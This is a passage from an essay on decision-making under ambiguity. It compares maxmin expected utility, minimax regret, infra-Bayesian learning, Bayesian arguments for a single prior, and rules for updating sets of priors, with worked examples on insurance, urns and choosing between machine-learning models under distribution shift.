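$$f\succsim g\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\ \text{ for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

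Suppose that heart disease would cost John 100 and that full insurance costs 40. Without insurance, his expected loss is between 25 and 53, depending on which calculator he uses. Under the rule, he should buy insurance if the price is below 25 and decline it if the price is above 53. At 40, the rule doesn't rank the two options.

This ranking fully satisfies independence and fairly represents what John knows, but he still has to decide whether to buy the policy. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2008) model him with the same pair of rankings that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use, linked by the same axiom of caution. Here the incomplete ranking is the unanimity rule, and it contains the preferences he could justify to other people. When it doesn't rank an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one, he chooses the sure one.

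MEU follows in two steps. Let $m$ be the lowest expected utility of $f$ under any distribution in the set. If a sure payoff is below $m$, $f$ has the higher expected utility under every distribution, so he takes $f$. If the sure payoff is above $m$, it is better than $f$ under at least one distribution, so by caution he takes the sure payoff. He therefore values $f$ at exactly $m$. John will pay up to 53 for his insurance, although it is worth 36 if he averages the calculators.

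The second step depends entirely on caution, and the alternatives are no less coherent. John might follow a rule of inertia and keep what he has unless a change is better by every calculator's estimate. He would then stay uninsured at 40.

In the language-model training example, the true chance that raters favour answer A lies between 0.72 and 0.88. Unanimity rules out a model that gives A a probability of 0.6, because 0.72 has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. But it doesn't rank 0.72 against 0.80, since each has a lower expected loss under some of those distributions.

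Caution can rank the two models by comparing each with a sure loss of 0.60. The model at 0.72 has an expected loss of at most 0.593, so by unanimity the designer prefers it to the sure loss. The model at 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.611 if the true chance is 0.72, so by caution she prefers the sure loss to it. She must then prefer the model at 0.72 to the model at 0.80. But the model at 0.80 does worse than the sure loss only if the true chance is below about 0.728, so caution makes the ranking depend on a small part of the range. The sure loss of 0.60 also isn't available to her, because no model has it.

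A designer who has a sure alternative, such as a human expert at a fixed price, can at least ask herself whether she accepts caution in that choice. When she is only comparing models, she must also assume that her preference between two models doesn't depend on what else she could choose, an assumption Nehring rejects.

### A wager with too many gods

In his reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Nehring agrees that nobody has shown the usual choices at the urn to be a rational response to missing information. But he thinks ambiguity is real and obliges a rational person to depart from expected utility. His slogan is that "robustness (not ambiguity aversion) is the rational response to ambiguity".

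His argument is a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise must choose between a secular life and one of many faiths, each with a jealous god. He knows nothing about which god exists, if any, so he admits every probability distribution. With 25 faiths, his expected payoffs are:

| | The god of his faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| One particular faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
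| A faith picked at random | −10.2 | −10.2 | −1 |

(The secular life has no god of its own, and a random pick is worth −10.2 whichever god exists.) A faith looks attractive, since it might gain him 19 over the secular life and can cost him only 1. Since he can't tell the faiths apart, he decides to draw lots. If there are $m$ faiths and one of the gods exists, the draw gives him

$$\frac1m\cdot 9+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot(-11)=-11+\frac{20}{m},$$

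which is below −10 as soon as there are more than 20 faiths. Drawing lots is then worse than the secular life whatever the truth is.

Blaise first blames the lottery for making his choice arbitrary, but picking a faith by the colour of the priests' robes would be no less arbitrary. Choosing a faith over the secular life makes sense only if he gives its god a probability of at least 5 percent. He has the same evidence for every god, so he would have to give each of them at least 5 percent, and with more than 20 gods the total would exceed 100 percent. Nehring concludes that Blaise has no good ground for any faith and should live a secular life.

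MEU gives the same advice, because a faith could bring him −11 and the secular life no worse than −10. The two arguments differ when the state bans every faith but one. The MEU chooser still compares −11 with −10 and stays secular. Nehring says the case against faith depended on the rival faiths being available, so it no longer applies.

He shows that this dependence on the menu is hard to avoid. Suppose one of three states will occur, Blaise knows nothing about which, and he may choose between options by drawing lots.

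| Menu | Robust choice |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2), (−2, −2, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0), (3, −2, −2), (5, −5, −5) | (3, −2, −2) |

The upper menu is the same as the wager, so Blaise picks (0, 0, 0), since drawing lots among the three risky options loses a third of a point in every state. For the lower menu, subtract (3, −2, −2) from every option, which leaves (−3, 2, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (2, −3, −3). Now it only matters whether the first state occurs. The first and last options mirror each other, so the best lottery between them is an even one. It loses half a point in every state, so zero is best. Adding back (3, −2, −2), which Nehring thinks should not affect the choice, turns zero into (3, −2, −2). So Blaise picks (0, 0, 0) over (3, −2, −2) from the upper menu, but (3, −2, −2) over (0, 0, 0) from the lower one.

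Such reversals look irrational if a choice expresses which option is better, since someone who prefers an apple to a pear should do so whatever else is in the basket. Nehring replies that Blaise has already used all his judgements about what is better, and they left these options unranked. A robust choice is a judgement about which option he can best support against the others on offer, so it naturally changes with the others. If he insists on consistency between menus, he has to give up independence, and under Nehring's other axioms he becomes an MEU chooser, a result Nehring calls "semi-rational".

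This is the most careful defence of departing from expected utility, and it gives a designer little reason to minimize worst-case loss. Nehring himself points out that maxmin expected utility can be lopsided. Suppose that hard cases make up between 20 and 60 percent of a hospital's patients, and every candidate model has a higher loss on them than on the others. The worst distribution for every model is then the one with 60 percent hard cases, so worst-case training amounts to ordinary training on that distribution.

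The rule Nehring once proposed instead scores each option under each extreme distribution by how far its expected utility lies along the range from the worst available to the best. It then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. If the insurance cost 40, John would have to toss a coin between buying and not buying. He would have to do the same at 26, even though buying might then save him 27 and could cost him only 1 more than going without. Nehring replies that if the stakes sway John so strongly, John should narrow his set of distributions. Nehring expects the rule to prove too simple.

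Minimax regret is closer to Nehring's argument than worst-case loss is. With 25 faiths on offer, it favors the secular life, whose largest regret is 19, compared with 20 for any one faith and 19.2 for a random one. With a single faith on offer, it favors the faith, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 19 for the secular life. A designer who minimizes her largest regret already lets her preference between two models depend on which others she considered, so she can cite Nehring in support, unlike a designer who minimizes worst-case loss.

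### Agents that cannot model their world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, starts from the limits on what an agent can represent. A Bayesian learner has strong guarantees if the true environment is one of its hypotheses, but an agent that shares its world with other agents can't count on this. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and then at least one player faces a strategy they had assumed the other wouldn't use.

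An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. For each action it gives a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and it is true if the actual distribution always lies in that set, even if it varies. For example, a robot could use precise probabilities for how objects move and wide sets for what people do. So the agent doesn't need a complete model of the world among its hypotheses, only a true partial one that is narrow enough to be useful.

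*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) uses a city's traffic lights as an example. The residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, split unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Each day, a controller sets the lights and counts the traffic. A setting that makes drivers wait 10 seconds on the beach road and 50 on the cinema road guarantees only that the average wait won't exceed 50 seconds, because everyone might go to the cinema. A setting with a 30-second wait on each road guarantees an average of 30.

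Write $h(x)$ for the set that the true hypothesis gives for action $x$. The best guarantee is

$$V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

where $r$ is the reward. The controller doesn't know $h$ at first, and its regret after $T$ days is $T\,V^*$ minus the total reward it expects to earn. This is an easier standard than the best fixed setting in hindsight. Kosoy accepts it as the price of assuming so little. In some problems with several steps per round, a learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, as Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out.

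Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out, picks the one with the highest guarantee, and plays that hypothesis's best action until the results either support it or rule out some hypotheses. This approach is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within each one. She proved that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds if the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure, so the average shortfall from the guarantee per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

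Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems and worked out which of them an agent can learn, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$. They also improved the linear bound so that it grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the dimension of the hypothesis space. Their algorithms may take impractically long to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a fast algorithm whose regret still grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast algorithm exists for them.

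These results partly answer Soares's objection that a maxmin chooser plays defensively forever. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses does about as well as the best guarantee that follows from any true one. Soares's coin bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 for a correct guess. Suppose such an agent has two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 and that it is between 0.55 and 0.6. If the narrower one is true, the agent will eventually earn at least about 10.5 cents a round on average. If it had only the wider hypothesis, it would decline every bet, whatever it observed.

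The theory shows that an agent can reach the maxmin value without knowing the true hypothesis, but it doesn't show that this value is the right target. In the traffic example, Kosoy assumes that the best setting under worst-case conditions is good enough. Kosoy and Pathak point to "natural axioms on preferences" that imply the rule, which leads back to uncertainty aversion.

### Whether learnability singles out maxmin

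Kosoy has also raised the possibility that learnability could justify maxmin without appeal to preferences. A class of hypotheses is learnable under a rule for judging policies if an agent that uses the rule, but doesn't know which hypothesis is true, can come arbitrarily close, as it cares more and more about the distant future, to the score it would have reached had it known. Some large and natural classes are learnable under maxmin but not under many other rules. For example, they generally aren't learnable under a rule that adds a worst case for speed to a worst case for safety, each under its own worst distribution.

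Two families of rules are known to meet the learnability criterion. One takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected reward over the set. The other contains optimistic rules, under which a larger set never scores lower. Kosoy leaves open whether any other rules meet the criterion. She thinks that if none do, maxmin would gain a new kind of justification, since earlier axiomatic theories of choice never used learnability as a criterion.

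The result would be interesting, but it wouldn't single out maxmin. Every weighted average passes the criterion, from maxmin, which gives all the weight to the worst case, to the one that gives all the weight to the best case. A designer would need some further reason to be a pessimist. The criterion also concerns an agent that acts and learns over a long time, so it has no obvious bearing on a designer who trains a predictor once on fixed data.

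### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent that averages over hypotheses when it has probabilities for them. When it doesn't, it keeps them all and values each policy under the worst one. A convex set contains infinitely many distributions, but the agent stores only its corners because only they can determine the worst case. When given ordinary probabilities for everything, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

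In one experiment the agent chooses between two arms whose chances of paying out may change at every step. Arm 1 pays with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected payout of at least 0.4. The rival agents with higher worst-case regret are each certain that the two chances sit at one particular combination of the ranges' endpoints. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread her probability evenly would also pull arm 2.

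They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $10 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent took just the closed box when the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it faced no ambiguity. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies instead of single actions.

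Their third experiment tests the worst-case rule itself. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the better arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agent starts with a fixed one.

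| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a well-informed Bayesian and does far better than a badly misinformed one. In the safe setting, it takes the worse arm almost every time, and its regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

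The regret figures imply that the trap lowers the average payoff from pulling the trapped arm by 10. If a Bayesian gives the risky world probability $a$, she values the better arm at $0.7-10a$ and the other at 0.3, so once she can tell them apart, she avoids the better one whenever $a$ is above 4 percent. The Bayesian who did so badly had set $a$ at 1 percent. A designer who can't say whether the chance of a trap is nearer 1 percent or 20 percent might feel that she has no usable probability and turn to the worst case. But if she gave those two figures even odds, she would put the chance at 10.5 percent, and maximizing expected utility would be enough to make her avoid the trap.

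## The Bayesian case for a single prior

Bayesians think a designer can always average over the possibilities she is unsure about, as she could with the two figures for the chance of a trap. Anyone who has to pick one option must weigh the possible truths against each other, and Bayesians think the clearest way to do this is to give each one a probability and maximize expected utility. Their main arguments apply even to a choice made only once.

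### Models that nothing beats

Suppose that a designer has three trained models, and that after release the data will either stay as they were in training or shift.

| Model | Loss without a shift | Loss under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Robust | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Compromise | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Neither of the other models does at least as well as the compromise both with and without the shift, but a lottery between them does. If the designer uses the robust model with probability two thirds and the average-loss model otherwise, her expected loss is 0.14 without the shift, the same as the compromise's, and 0.60 under it, compared with 0.75 for the compromise. The compromise also never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability $s$ of the shift. The expected losses are $0.10+0.90s$ for the average-loss model, $0.16+0.24s$ for the robust model and $0.14+0.61s$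 for the compromise. The compromise beats the robust model only if $s$ is below 5.4 percent, and it beats the average-loss model only if $s$ is above 13.8 percent, so it never beats both. The average-loss model is best when $s$ is below 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the robust model is best when $s$ is above it.

The complete-class theorem connects these two facts. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well under every truth and better under some. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, if a procedure is not best on average for any prior, then another procedure is best on average for some prior and has no higher risk under any truth. So a designer loses nothing by considering only procedures that are best for some prior.

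This can be seen on a graph where each model is a point, with its loss without a shift on the horizontal axis and its loss under the shift on the vertical axis. Lotteries over the models fill in the space between the points, and the admissible choices lie along the lower left edge of the resulting shape. The slope of a line that touches the shape at one of these choices gives the odds at which that choice is best. From the average-loss model to the robust one, the edge drops 0.60 while moving 0.06 to the right, so the odds are ten to one against a shift, which is the probability of 1/11 above.

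Wald's conditions matter when there are infinitely many possible truths. Suppose someone estimates an average, which could be any number, from one normally distributed measurement. Reporting the measurement is admissible, but any ordinary prior would make her pull the estimate towards the values she expected. Her estimate approaches the measurement only as her prior gets wider and wider. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, found a version of Wald's result that needs no such conditions, as long as lotteries between procedures are allowed. A procedure is admissible exactly when it is best on average, among ordinary procedures, for a prior that gives every possible truth some positive weight, which may be infinitely small.

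In his 1971 preface to a new edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) concluded from results of this kind that careful study of admissibility "leads almost inexorably to the recognition of personal probabilities". A designer who avoids dominated procedures already acts as though she had a prior, so she might as well ask whether she believes it.

I think the theorem supports less than this. The worst-case rule picks the robust model, which is best for every $s$ above 1/11, so the theorem gives no reason to reject that choice. It also doesn't require the same prior to lie behind every choice. For example, the minimax estimator of an error rate corresponds to a different prior for each sample size, and it is admissible at all of them. A Bayesian needs the sure-thing principle or something like it to get a single prior for all her choices. The theorem is still a useful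 check. If a choice is best only under a prior that the designer finds silly, she should have some other reason for it.

### Ignoring the evidence

Savage objects to worst-case rules because they can make evidence worthless. A man is about to use a ladder when he realizes it may be defective. He can use it or throw it away and buy a new one.

| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
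| Use the old one | −10 | +1 |

Suppose an inspector examines the ladder for free, and she passes every sound ladder and one defective ladder in a thousand. If the man follows her verdict, he gets +1 when the ladder is sound and an average of −1.009 when it is defective. If he buys a new ladder whatever she reports, he gets −1 in both cases. The best worst case is −1, so under the rule he ignores her report and throws the ladder away. A Bayesian would follow her verdict unless he had been more than 99.5 percent sure beforehand that the ladder was defective. Savage called the rule "utterly untenable for statistics".

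This result does not arise if the set of distributions excludes near-certainty of a defect. If the man's probabilities for a defect run from zero to one half, following the inspector is worth at least −0.0045, and he follows her. The objection therefore applies when the worst case is taken over every possible truth, as in Wald's statement of his rule, or over an ambiguity set that contains some hopeless case.

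Designers do sometimes use such sets. Suppose a model must predict whether patients at five hospitals will recover, without knowing which hospital a patient is in, and its loss is the squared error of its stated probability. At one hospital the records are so bad that the labels are no better than coin tosses. A model that outputs one half for every patient has a loss of 0.25 at all five hospitals. Any model that outputs something else for the kinds of patient treated at the hospital with bad records has a higher loss there. If all the hospitals treat the same kinds of patient, training to minimize the worst hospital's loss therefore yields a model that outputs one half for everybody, however informative the other four hospitals' records are. Savage discusses the same problem with a coin instead of patients and calls the recommendation absurd.

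His remedy was to apply the minimax rule to regret, which he called loss. In the ladder example, the largest regret is 2 if the man ignores the inspector and 0.009 if he follows her. At the hospital with the bad records, even the best model has a loss of 0.25, so regret subtracts 0.25 from every model's loss there.

The remedy has limits, some of which Savage recognized. In 1954 he imagined an even-money bet that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, the bettor should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take it, although almost anyone would have gladly bet the other way. He also considered a version of the error-rate problem with about 100,000 cases. The minimax estimator then lowers the maximum risk by only 0.6 percent, and a person will prefer the observed frequency unless she is at least 84 percent sure that the true rate lies between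 0.4 and 0.6. Savage argued that people who reject the minimax estimator here reveal that they have views about which rates are likely.

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputed that regret escapes the original objection at all, and gave a case in which minimax regret disregards information while minimax on plain payoffs does not. It isn't hard to construct one:

| Truth | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
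|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 |

A test that costs 0.1 can distinguish truth 3 from truth 4 but not truth 1 from truth 2. Without the test, tossing a coin between A and B keeps the largest regret to 4. With it, the regret is still at least 4 under at least one of truths 1 and 2, and the fee brings the largest regret to 4.1. Someone who minimizes her largest regret therefore refuses the test. Someone who maximizes her lowest payoff buys it, because it raises that payoff from −3 to −0.1. Under each rule, whether information about the other truths is worth having depends on the truth that is worst by that rule's measure.

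### A Bayesian who trains for the worst case

A Bayesian can still choose the robust model. If she thinks the shift has a 20 percent chance, her expected loss is 0.208 with the robust model and 0.28 with the average-loss model. If she thinks it has a 2 percent chance, her expected losses are 0.165 and 0.118, and she chooses the average-loss model. The worst-case rule picks the robust model either way, because that model's worst-case loss is 0.40 and the other's is 1.00. It would do so even if the chance of a shift were one in a million, although the robust model's loss would then be 0.06 higher in practically every case.

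A designer can make the rule less extreme by capping the probability of the shift. If her ambiguity set lets $s$ range from zero to 20 percent, she makes the same choice as a Bayesian who sets $s$ at 20 percent, as with the uncertain share of hard cases at the hospital. If her best guess is 5 percent, she expects to lose 0.027 per case by using the cap instead.

A Bayesian with data from the shifted setting would normally do better still by training on her own weighted average of the two losses. She has reason to train on the worst case when she can't build that average, or when the worst-case method gives her the best candidate she can find.

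Savage described another circumstance in which he would accept a minimax choice himself. A person's probabilities are often vague, and he may not trust them enough to rely on them heavily. If the minimax act can't do much worse than the best act, and its rivals might, he can reasonably take it even though his rough probabilities favour a rival. The two models are such a case, since the robust model's largest regret is 0.06 and the average-loss model's is 0.60. A designer who would say 5 percent if pressed, but has little faith in the figure, can justify choosing the robust model by its small maximum regret. Savage offered this as a rule of thumb, and by 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

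Savage also applied the rule to groups whose members share goals but not beliefs, such as a jury. Suppose half of a company's engineers put the probability of the shift at 2 percent and the other half put it at 30 percent. By the first group's probabilities, the robust model has the higher expected loss, by 0.047 per case. By the second group's, the average-loss model has the higher expected loss, by 0.138. The rule chooses the robust model as the compromise that leaves nobody feeling too badly treated, even though every engineer is a Bayesian. Savage objected that this is undemocratic, since the answer would be the same if only one engineer put the probability at 30 percent.

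### Robustness as a habit

The ideal Bayesian has a prior over every way the world could be and unlimited computing power. Designers have a few weeks and can plan only for the distribution shifts they think of. On one common view, ambiguity aversion would be a fault in the ideal agent but is a sensible habit for people, especially when someone else may be setting the odds.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality along these lines. The first maximizes expected utility as though thinking took no time or effort, and the second takes that time and effort into account. Suppose the designer thinks the shift's probability is either 5 or 15 percent, with each equally likely. Her average is 10 percent, so she slightly favours the robust model. Finding out which figure is right would make her switch half the time, saving 0.027 per case when she does, so it is worth about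 0.0135 per case. If the model will handle a thousand cases, an investigation isn't worth doing if the time and effort it takes are equivalent to more than 13.5 units of loss. If her range ran from 10 to 20 percent instead, a more precise figure wouldn't help her, because the robust model is better throughout that range.

Copying the ideal agent in only one respect can also backfire. A designer might list three possible shifts, give them a total probability of 4 percent, and choose the average-loss model. She has a single prior, as a Bayesian should, but it gives no probability to any shift she didn't think of. If unlisted shifts occur in one release out of ten and do similar damage, she would have done better with a crude habit of preferring robust models. The essay *Against strong bayesianism* makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that studying an ideal Bayesian, who in effect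 simulates every possible universe, teaches us little about thinking.

Soares accepts that people can't produce exact probabilities on demand, and he thinks they should leave room for what they haven't imagined. He still advises them to work out as much as they can and then act on the average of the probabilities that remain plausible, since declining to choose is also a choice. A designer who knows her lists of possible shifts are incomplete can follow this advice by adding an entry for shifts she hasn't thought of, with a probability based on how often such shifts have surprised her before.

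The habit of always choosing the robust model also needs a Bayesian justification. Across many projects with losses like those in the table, it does better than always choosing the average-loss model only if a shift occurs in more than one project in eleven, so a designer whose data rarely change should not adopt it.

### One prior or a set

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can reply that the Bayesian's single probability is no better founded than a set of them. Gilboa and Marinacci, who distrust arbitrary priors, add that if someone has good reasons for her probabilities, other people ought to share them. They also think Ellsberg's urns make the Bayesian's task look easier than it is. When nobody knows anything about the mix of black and white balls, the symmetry between the colours suggests a probability of one half for each. Most real uncertainty, such as whether a war will break out, has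 no such symmetry.

The choice of prior can change which model a designer releases. Suppose one of her last 18 releases met a shift. If she starts by weighting all shift rates equally, she estimates the rate at 2/20, or 10 percent, and picks the robust model. If she starts from Jeffreys' prior, which favours rates near zero and one, she estimates it at 1.5/19, or 7.9 percent, and picks the average-loss model. Both priors are standard choices for someone with no particular view.

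In this example, the Bayesian need not worry much about which prior to use. The two priors favor different models only because both estimates are close to the break-even point, where the models have nearly the same expected loss. Whichever model she picks, its expected loss under the other prior is at most 0.008 per case higher than the alternative's. Without past releases to go on, she has no such assurance. Weighting all rates equally would give the shift a probability of one half, and it would be hard to refute someone who said 1 percent instead.

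But using a set still leaves her with an arbitrary choice. If her set of shift probabilities stops at 9 percent, the worst-case rule picks the average-loss model, and if it stops at 10 percent, the rule picks the robust one. The upper end of the set determines the choice of model, just as the Bayesian's single probability does, and someone has to choose that upper end. I think the charge of arbitrariness gives the designer a good reason to admit that she holds a range of probabilities, but no reason to act on the worst end of it.

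On the Bayesian view, a designer has to justify each worst-case objective by facts about the problem. The shift may have a probability above one in eleven, a customer may need a limit on the loss, or working out a better answer may take more effort than the improvement is worth. If the fact she relies on turns out to be false, she should go back to the average-loss model. A dislike of unknown odds would still favour the robust model, but a Bayesian doesn't count that dislike as a reason.

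## Updating a set of distributions on new evidence

When a Bayesian learns something, she drops the possibilities it rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The usual argument for this procedure, Bayes' rule, is that it protects her plans, meaning that whatever she judged best in advance, should this evidence arrive, is still best when it does. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, prove that for someone who maximizes expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only rule that protects every plan without depending on which options she has.

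An MEU chooser can apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in her set, but she also has to decide whether to keep the distributions that gave the evidence much lower probability than others did. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which to keep, and economists have proposed several rules that do.

### The urn after "not yellow"

Someone draws a ball from the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones, and tells the bettor that it isn't yellow. The bets on black and on black-or-yellow now amount to the same thing, as do the bets on red and on red-or-yellow. If $r$ is the share of red balls in the urn, anywhere from zero to two thirds, Bayes' rule gives

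$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{r}{\tfrac13+r}.$$

Prior-by-prior updating applies this to every $r$. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distribution that gave "not yellow" the highest probability, the one with 80 red balls and no yellow ones.

| Rule | Chance of black | MEU value of black | MEU value of red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 1/3 to 1 | 10/3 | 0 | black |
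| Maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 10/3 | 20/3 | red |

Before the draw, the MEU bettor preferred black to red when yellow paid nothing, and red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow when yellow paid 10. Prior-by-prior updating preserves the first preference and reverses the second, while maximum-likelihood updating does the opposite.

A rule that depends only on the evidence gives her the same set in both cases, so it can at best make black and red equally good. Hanany and Klibanoff show that even this fails once there is a third option. Suppose she may also take a payment of 6 if the ball is black or red, with the same payment on yellow as the other bets. Before the draw she turns it down both times. When yellow pays nothing, this option is worth 2 and the bet on black is worth 10/3. When yellow pays 10, it is worth 6 and the bet on red-or-yellow is worth 20/3. After she learns "not yellow", the third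 option pays 6 for certain. She must now give black a probability of at least 0.6 to stay with black, and red a probability of at least 0.6 to stay with red, so no single set works in both cases.

There is a reasonable argument for each rule. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) observes that hearing a ball is not of one unknown colour suggests that the urn holds more of the other. That favours maximum likelihood, but the rule goes much too far, ruling out any yellow balls after one draw. A Bayesian who thought every mix equally likely would raise her estimate of the number of red balls only from 40 to about 47, and would give black and red even odds for the drawn ball.

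The case for prior-by-prior updating relies on the unanimity rule. In *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, Faro and Lefort (2019) require consistency over time only for preferences that hold under every distribution. They add a version of the caution axiom for choices after the news, and prior-by-prior updating with MEU follows. In the urn example, the ranking of black and red depends on the distribution both before and after the news. The cautious choice changes, but Faro and Lefort don't think it has to stay the same.

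### Keeping the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff instead start from the plan their bettor makes before the draw for what to do if the ball isn't yellow. When she learns that it isn't, she applies Bayes' rule to the distributions in her set under which the plan is still the best choice, and discards enough of the others to stick to it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein work this through for a bettor who plans to choose red because yellow would have paid 10. She must discard every distribution with fewer than 20 red balls, which is a chance of red below 1/6. Red and black then each have a chance between 1/3 and 2/3. Both bets are worth 10/3, so she has no reason to abandon her plan. The cut-off is higher if she can also toss a coin between the two bets, which gives her a sure 5 after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff allow this, and in their version she keeps only distributions with at least as many red balls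 as black.

If yellow would have paid nothing, her plan was to choose black, and she needn't discard any distributions. So after the same news about the same urn, she thinks the chance of red is at least 1/3 if she had one plan, but could be zero if she had the other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this hard to accept. They say beliefs should change only in response to facts, and the payment on yellow gives her no information about the ball.

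Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge this dependence and, following the economist Mark Machina, hold that someone who breaks the sure-thing principle can't update consistently without it. They also prove that any consistent rule must take the available options into account, and that such a rule can preserve her choice of plan but not her ranking of all the plans she might have chosen.

I think the dependence matters less than another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaints, that the rule doesn't help the bettor decide. A Bayesian can wait for the evidence and then work out what to do given what she has seen, but this bettor must already have a complete plan, and the update only supplies beliefs to match it. The rule would give no guidance to a designer who meets data she never planned for.

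### Between the two extremes

In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) looks for a middle way between keeping every distribution and keeping only the most successful ones. His example is Kate, a saver who consults three experts about the economy.

| Expert | Growth | No change | Shrinkage | Chance of no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 | 10/12 |
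| 3 | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 11/12 |

Unemployment then rises, which rules out growth. Prior-by-prior updating has Kate take the first expert as seriously as before, and maximum-likelihood updating has her drop the second, who did almost as well as the third. Under Kovach's partial Bayesian updating, she picks a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and keeps each distribution $P$ in her set $\mathcal{P}$ for which

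$$P(E)\ \ge\ t\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}Q(E),$$

where $E$ is what she has learned. A threshold of 0 gives prior-by-prior updating and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood. With 0.8, she keeps the second and third experts and drops the first.

In the urn example, a threshold of one half discards exactly the distributions with fewer than 20 red balls, so black and red tie. With a lower threshold she bets on black, and with a higher one on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein derived the set for a threshold of one half from the plan, but here it follows from the evidence and doesn't depend on what yellow would have paid.

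In *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, Cheng (2019) shrinks the whole set part of the way towards the maximum-likelihood distributions and then applies Bayes' rule. At the urn, shrinking by a quarter raises the lowest share of red from zero to 1/6 and gives the same tie. The two rules differ for Kate. If she shrinks her set halfway towards the third expert's distribution, it still contains the average of the first and third experts' distributions, which put the chance of no growth at 2/3, but it no longer contains the second expert's, which put it at 5/6. Kovach's axioms forbid this, because they require anyone who keeps a distribution to keep every distribution that gave the evidence a higher probability.

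She has to choose a number under both rules. Kovach treats the threshold as subjective and lets it vary with the evidence, for example if she doubts the evidence's source.

### Carrying the other branch along

The infra-Bayesian theory of Kosoy and Appel avoids discarding anything. After "not yellow", the bettor keeps two things for each distribution: the original probabilities of black and red, without rescaling, and the expected payoff from the branch that didn't occur. If yellow would have paid $g$, a bet that pays $x$ on black and $z$ on red is worth

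$$\min_{0\le r\le 2/3}\Big[\tfrac13x+r z+\big(\tfrac23-r\big)g\Big].$$

If $g=0$, black is worth 10/3 and red is worth 0. If $g=10$, black is worth 10/3 and red 20/3. These are the values that the four original bets had before the draw, so she never wants to change her plan. (The theory then shifts and rescales the values, which leaves their order alone.)

Keeping the original probabilities also preserves information about how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Under the distribution for an urn without red balls, "not yellow" had a probability of only one third, so payoffs after that news are weighted by one third.

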